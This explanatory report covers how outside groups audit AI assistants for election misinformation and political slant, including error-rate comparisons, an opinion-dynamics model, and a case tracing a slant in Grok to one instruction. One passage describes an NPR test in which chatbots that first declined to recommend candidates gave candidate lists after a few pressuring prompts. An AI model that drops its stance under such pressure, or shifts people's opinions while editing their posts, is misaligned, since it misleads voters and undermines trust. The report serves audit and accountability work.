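The bookkeeper can't tell from one answer whether her assistant always makes pension reforms sound alarming, or whether a second assistant does the same. Outside auditors can find out by systematically putting the same questions to several assistants thousands of times. The results can show people which assistant to avoid, and bad publicity may push a provider to fix a fault.

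### How an audit works

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes each step of an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit research group. The audit tested how six assistants handled questions about the American midterm elections.

1. They chose the questions. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions based on past controversies or disputed claims.
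2. They chose the product and account. They used the models that each company offers free of charge, with web search on, a location in the right state and no earlier conversation.
3. They decided how often to ask. Each assistant got every question once in English and once in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers.
4. They coded the answers. With help from a language model, seven analysts sorted the answers to ordinary questions into accurate, incomplete, outdated and wrong. They then rechecked a sample of 300.
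5. They compared the answers with a baseline, which they had compiled beforehand from official sources.

Answers to ordinary questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong 29 percent of the time in English and 45 percent of the time in Spanish. These rates are probably higher than the national ones, because the auditors picked states with changing rules or a history of disputes.

With only 150 ordinary English answers per assistant, the scores have a margin of error of roughly 5 to 8 percentage points. GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini 3.5 Flash (89 to 84 percent) could therefore be chance, but its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 (64 percent) is too large to be chance.

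### Why audits of one election disagree

Several other groups tested assistants before the same election. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers copied their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions (Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

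*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes a Princeton audit of questions about voting procedures and eligibility. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a test by the company Forum AI. In the *Washington Post*'s *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026), Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every American county.

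| Audit | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton, in Bode and Groome | Inaccurate answer about voting | About 5 to 8% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | Outdated or inaccurate fact about voting logistics | 13.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | Incomplete, outdated or wrong answer | 29% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg | At least one factual error about elections | Nearly 36% |
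| Schaul and Duncan | Not naming the address's congressional district | 48% |

Much of the spread comes from how auditors defined an error and how difficult the task was. Without the incomplete answers, the 29 percent falls to 12 percent, close to the 13.9 percent in the autocomplete test. An error rate therefore means little unless readers know what the auditors asked and what they counted as an error.

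### The developer-interface dispute

In the autocomplete test, 5.9 percent of the October answers on voting logistics could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information in a third of its answers, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth.

McQue (2026) covered the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes the NPR story, Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, which programmers use to connect their own software to a model. Some of the Claude app's safeguards may not have been active there. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers through both the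 interface and the website and found them comparable.

The objection is reasonable, because a provider's standing instructions can change answers a great deal. The nonprofit's reply addresses it directly, but the comparison was internal, so outsiders can't tell how many questions it covered. De la Fuente and colleagues also got weak results from Claude, but they too used a developer interface, so their audit doesn't settle the matter. Publishing answers to the same questions from both the interface and the app would settle it.

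NPR also tested five chatbots by posing as three invented New York voters. At first, all five declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, some saying that the voter was in a hurry, all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter. OpenAI said the test did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic had found requests for voting advice in only about 0.01 percent of American Claude conversations in one September week. But such a test can show how an assistant responds to pressure, even if few users apply it.

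### How small edits could spread through a network

Most audits count faults without finding their cause. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) traces one fault to a single line of instructions. It also models what happens when an AI system rewrites or explains the posts people read on a social network.

In the first experiment, nine models from five families were told to improve people's posts on contested topics while preserving the meaning. Their edits still shifted the opinions expressed, mostly in the same direction across families. Models that expressed a favorable view of atheism when asked directly tended to shift posts against it. An auditor who only asked the models for their opinions would have got the direction of this bias wrong.

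In the mathematical model, an opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). At each step, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of two things: the opinion she started with, which has weight *λ*, and the opinions of the people she follows as they appear after AI editing, which have weight 1 − *λ*. In the simplest version, the AI turns an opinion *x* into

*mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*.

This pulls every post toward a fixed point *ν*, and the pull is stronger when *m* is smaller. If everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, the average opinion ends up moving by

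(1 − *λ*)/(*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*))

times the average shift from one round of editing.

Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.40, *ν* is 0.60 and *m* is 0.9. One round of editing raises the average by 0.02. If *λ* is 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.9 and the average settles near 0.44. If *λ* is 0.1, the multiplier is 4.7 and the average settles near 0.49. The shift grows because readers partly adopt the edited opinions and then write posts that the AI edits again. The average can't pass *ν*, however many rounds follow.

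Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using edits measured from a real model. When 60 percent of users let the AI edit their posts, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-round shift. The simulation assumes that those users accept every edit and that readers respond to an edited post as they would to its author's own words.

### Tracing a slant in Grok to one instruction

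The audit examined "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X in which Grok adds context to a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion through the developer interface five times each, using the instructions that X publishes for the feature. Grok returned three claims each time, or 1,170 in total. An OpenAI model then classified each claim as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

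Thirty-five percent of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts supported the post, and 10 percent opposed it. Most of its claims about pro-life posts supported the post, and 4 percent opposed it. After accounting for repeated measurements, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimate that Grok's claims supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice posts, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

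They then removed each of the four guidelines in the instructions in turn. One was for Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Including it added about 20 points to the gap, which was otherwise too small to distinguish from chance.

This second step largely avoids the question of what neutral context would look like. The 24-point gap alone doesn't prove a slant, because the right mix of claims may differ between the two sets of posts. But the posts stayed the same when the guideline was removed, so the 20-point change must come from the guideline. The results cover one topic and posts from 2016, and the OpenAI model may have misclassified some claims. Outsiders can't run this test on an assistant whose instructions are secret.

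### Variation, updates and missing records

Because answers vary between runs, auditors need to repeat each question. If an assistant gives a wrong filing deadline one time in ten, an auditor who asks once will probably miss the fault, while one who asks 30 times has a 96 percent chance of seeing it.

An assistant's answers also differ between users. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists subscription tier, location, language and earlier conversations among the causes. Most auditors use blank accounts, whereas the bookkeeper's assistant has years of notes about her. Auditors can invent user histories, as NPR did in a simple way, but they can't try every combination. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers studying the midterms were still working out how to analyze such data rigorously.

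Audit results go out of date when a provider changes its assistant. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated Claude's instructions on voting advice. In the autocomplete test, the assistants began citing social media much less in October. Repeated testing catches such changes. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT team that asked a dozen models 12,000 questions almost daily during the 2024 campaign and collected more than 16 million answers.

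Usually only the user and the provider have a record of a chat, whereas anyone can look up an old newspaper. An auditor can ask an assistant typical questions but doesn't know what people were actually told.

Auditors can check an answer about a registration deadline against the law, but to judge how an answer frames a pension reform, they have to choose a baseline. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with ordinary search, but quotes a researcher who points out that search was never neutral either. Stray and colleagues used approval from both political sides as the baseline, but accurate answers can fail to get that approval. The choice of questions can also bias a test. For example, the autocomplete study included common attacks on Democratic candidates, but its summary mentions none on Republicans.

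### Providers' own bias tests

Anthropic tests for political bias with pairs of opposite requests. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens health care, then that the law weakens it. The model scores well if both answers are equally detailed and engaged. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic scored its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97, Grok 4 at 96, GPT-5 at 89 and Llama 4 at 66.

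Anthropic published its method and test questions, so others can repeat the test, and it did not rank its own model first. But *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that the site could not find how many pairs or which grader Anthropic used for the 99 percent score it reported for its newest models in October. In the site's own test, two Claude models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. Even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate near 90 percent, so the site's test neither confirms nor refutes Anthropic's figure.

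A model can pass a paired test and still give slanted answers. The test measures whether a model helps both sides equally when they ask for arguments, but the bookkeeper asks what a reform would do. Grok 4 scored 96 percent on a paired test, yet a later Grok model favored pro-life posts when it ran under X's instructions for one feature. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and tests differ, but a model's good score doesn't show that every product built on it is even-handed.

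Providers can test their real apps with all safeguards on, and they know what people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations, which no outside auditor could do. Independent auditors have less data, but they have no product to defend and can publish results that a provider would rather withhold.

### What European law lets outsiders examine

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", pay for independent audits, and give vetted researchers access to data for studying those risks. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

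The law covers assistants unevenly. The Commission has designated the search engine that includes Google's AI Overviews and the platform where Grok's explanations appear. A standalone assistant that answers one person privately is not clearly a platform or a search engine, although its web-search function may count as a search engine.

The AI Act, a separate EU law, covers the underlying models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself or through independent experts, and to demand technical access to them. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Tsirtsis and colleagues call the act "not yet in force", which is out of date for general-purpose models.

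Their main legal argument still holds. They doubt that slanted but accurate wording would count as a systemic risk under either law, since the usual examples are illegal content, discrimination and disinformation. The stricter rules for AI that influences elections apply only to systems intended to influence them. Evaluating a model separately from the product that uses it could also miss a slant that comes from the product's instructions, as Grok's slant did.

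### What a concentration audit would measure

An assistant could pass every test of accuracy and bias and still be the only source that millions of people consult. Its remaining mistakes and any later change to its instructions would then reach all of them. An audit of concentration would measure how much people depend on each assistant and what the assistants share.

| Measure | How auditors could obtain it | Who holds the data |
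|---|---|---|
| Attention share by task | Record every source that a sample of people use for news, tax, shopping and so on | Browsing panels, in part; each provider sees only its own product |
| Shared components | List the models, search indexes and suppliers behind each product | Providers and their suppliers |
| Error correlation | Put the same questions to all assistants and count matching mistakes | Anyone who can use the products |

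Attention share is hard to estimate even for elections. Evertune, a marketing company with a private panel, reports in *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* that 70 to 85 percent of people who prompted AI models about the parties or the midterms did so on ChatGPT. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which 8 percent of American adults had used a chatbot for information on the 2026 election, but Schaul and Duncan cite another in which two in five had.

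If four-fifths of those people used only ChatGPT, its attention share for election information would be about 6 percent using the first figure and 32 percent using the second. If each also used three other sources, that share would be 1.6 or 8 percent. A provider can't narrow this range from its own records. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of American Claude.ai conversations touched on politics on Election Day, but Anthropic doesn't know what else those users read.

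Outsiders can measure part of this with volunteers. *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Pew Research Center, 2025) uses a month of browsing records that Pew bought from 900 adults who had agreed to tracking. Linking the assistant's errors for one person across tax, shopping and health would require access to that person's private chats. The provider could count these linked errors itself and release only the totals, but auditors would need a way to check them.

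A list of shared components should include sources of information as well as software. In October 2026, Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) found that AI platforms had used the firm's polls in answers about 15 midterm races. Major poll aggregators, including the *New York Times*, had used them too. An auditor who checked the platforms' answers against those aggregators might have marked them correct, because the aggregators contained the same false data.

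### When the government defines neutrality

Official bias tests could give a government power over how AI models frame information, which is the power auditors are supposed to limit. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". AllMind AI's *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* links Anthropic's release of its bias test to the administration's pressure over "woke AI".

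A government is entitled to set standards for what it buys, but a provider that wants the contract may meet them by retraining the model it also sells to everyone else. If all the large providers train for the same official test, their assistants will frame contested subjects more similarly, and whoever writes the questions will influence all of them at once. The next administration could also change which position the test treats as the midpoint.

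The danger is smaller if the law requires disclosure but leaves the judgment to others. It could require providers to publish their instructions, keep a dated record of changes and give researchers with differing views access to data, without creating an official score. Tsirtsis and colleagues needed only X's published instructions and paid access to Grok to find the guideline behind its slant. Regulators would still have to check that the published instructions are the ones in use.
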